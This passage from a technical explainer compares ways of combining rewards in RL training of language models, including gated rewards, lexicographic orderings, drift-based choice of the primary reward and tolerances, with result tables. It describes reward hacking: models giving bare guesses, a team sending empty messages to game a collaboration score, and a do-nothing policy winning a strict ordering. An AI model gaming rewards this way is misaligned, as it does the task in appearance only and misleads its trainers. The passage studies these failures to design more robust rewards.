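| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, AND rule | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1.7B, gate | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| 4B, AND rule | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| 4B, gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

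Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate shortened answers by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, and lowered pass@4 by 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. It also produced more short correct answers than the AND rule, which rewards only short correct answers. This is probably because the gate also rewards long correct answers, so the model keeps learning to solve problems while it learns to be brief.

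When the planted reward favored negative answers, training with the gate gave pass@4 scores of 0.494 and 0.632, about the same as training on correctness alone. In programming, when the auxiliary reward favored fast programs, the gate matched or slightly exceeded correctness-only training, and the programs ran 11% to 14% faster.

Standardisation still affects the gate. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards take only two values, and GRPO pushes towards the short answers equally hard for any λ above zero. This does less harm than pushing towards wrong answers, but a model may learn to skip steps it needs on harder problems, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

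The theorem also assumes that each reward is either 0 or 1. If the primary score can take values in between, the gate trades it off against the secondary score, and the outcome depends on λ. In the running example, we can multiply accuracy by (1 + λ·efficiency)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, Careful scores 0.52, Balanced 0.43, Quick 0.29 and Idle 0. When λ is above about 3.2, Balanced scores higher than Careful.

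### Electing the primary reward

Designers usually know which reward is primary. Li and colleagues also propose a way to find out, based on how far each reward moves the model when used alone. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps. Each copy then writes responses to new prompts, and the program calculates

drift = average of log(probability under the copy / probability under the original model) per token.

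The reward with the smallest drift becomes the primary one, and training starts again from the original model. The idea is that a model exploiting a flawed or easy reward usually writes something the original model would almost never write, such as an answer with no working.

Correctness had the smaller drift in all eight main comparisons. For the smaller model, for example, the drift was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. The calculation has to use text from the trained copy. When the researchers used text from the original model, the larger model's drift was 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, which would have selected brevity. The original model almost never writes bare guesses, so its text shows little of the change.

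Drift measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is, which may have little to do with its importance. Suppose a model already uses the required format in every response. Training on the format reward alone would change nothing, so format would have no drift and be chosen as the priority. The gate would then reward correctness and brevity whenever the format was right, which amounts to the plain sum that caused the collapse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. If designers already know that correctness comes first, they are better off setting that priority themselves.

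### Ties, tiny gains and flawed priorities

Two trained policies almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so the lower-priority metrics may never count under a strict ordering. Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid this, because all right answers tie. For other metrics, designers need a threshold or a tolerance.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use a tolerance for simulated robots. Each task permits every action whose value is close enough to the best, and lower-priority tasks choose among the permitted actions. The training method also rewards varied behaviour, which helps it find many near-optimal actions and leaves more room for the lower priorities. The overall value of an action is

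ln(c1) + ... + ln(c_(n−1)) + Qn,

where each c is 1 if the corresponding task permits the action and 0 if it doesn't, and Qn is the action's value for the last task. Since ln(1) is 0 and ln(0) is minus infinity, a forbidden action can never win, however good it is for the last task. This single score doesn't contradict the theorem that no ordinary reward can express a lexicographic goal. It depends on values learned in a particular environment, and it allows infinite penalties.

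Designers should measure a tolerance from the best available result rather than between pairs of policies. Suppose they treat accuracies within 0.01 of each other as tied and break ties by efficiency. Policies A, B and C have accuracies of 0.800, 0.793 and 0.786, and efficiency increases from A to C. B beats A and C beats B on efficiency, but A beats C on accuracy, so the rule gives no overall winner.

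Under a strict ordering, a tiny gain in the top objective also outweighs any loss in the lower ones. In the running example, ranking violations first, then accuracy, then efficiency sensibly picks Careful, but only because its violation rate is exactly zero. If the rate were 0.0001, the ordering would pick Idle, which commits no violations because it does nothing. Setting a limit of 0.01 on violations would make Careful the choice again, but the designers would have to choose and defend that number. Small differences may also be noise, since an accuracy of 0.80 on a test of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 0.013. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that people refuse to trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

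A flawed metric does the most damage when it has top priority. If collaboration ranks first, the team sends an empty message at every step, because no loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in its collaboration score. In a weighted sum, losses on the other metrics at least count against that gain. One remedy is to give top priority to the metric that is hardest to game, such as a check against a known answer. A threshold also limits the damage, as in constrained optimisation. A gate limits the harm from flawed auxiliary metrics but doesn't prevent it. If collaboration were the auxiliary reward, the team would still send empty messages on the tasks it gets right.

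Some tasks have no single primary goal. A medical assistant, for example, should be both helpful and safe, and its designers may not accept that either goal always comes first. Li and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Designers could require a minimum standard on both goals before rewarding anything else, but this is an all-or-nothing reward again, and a weak model may rarely earn it. They could also give several goals top priority together, as *EvoIdeator* does with its five primary items, but they would still have to decide how much of one goal to trade for another.
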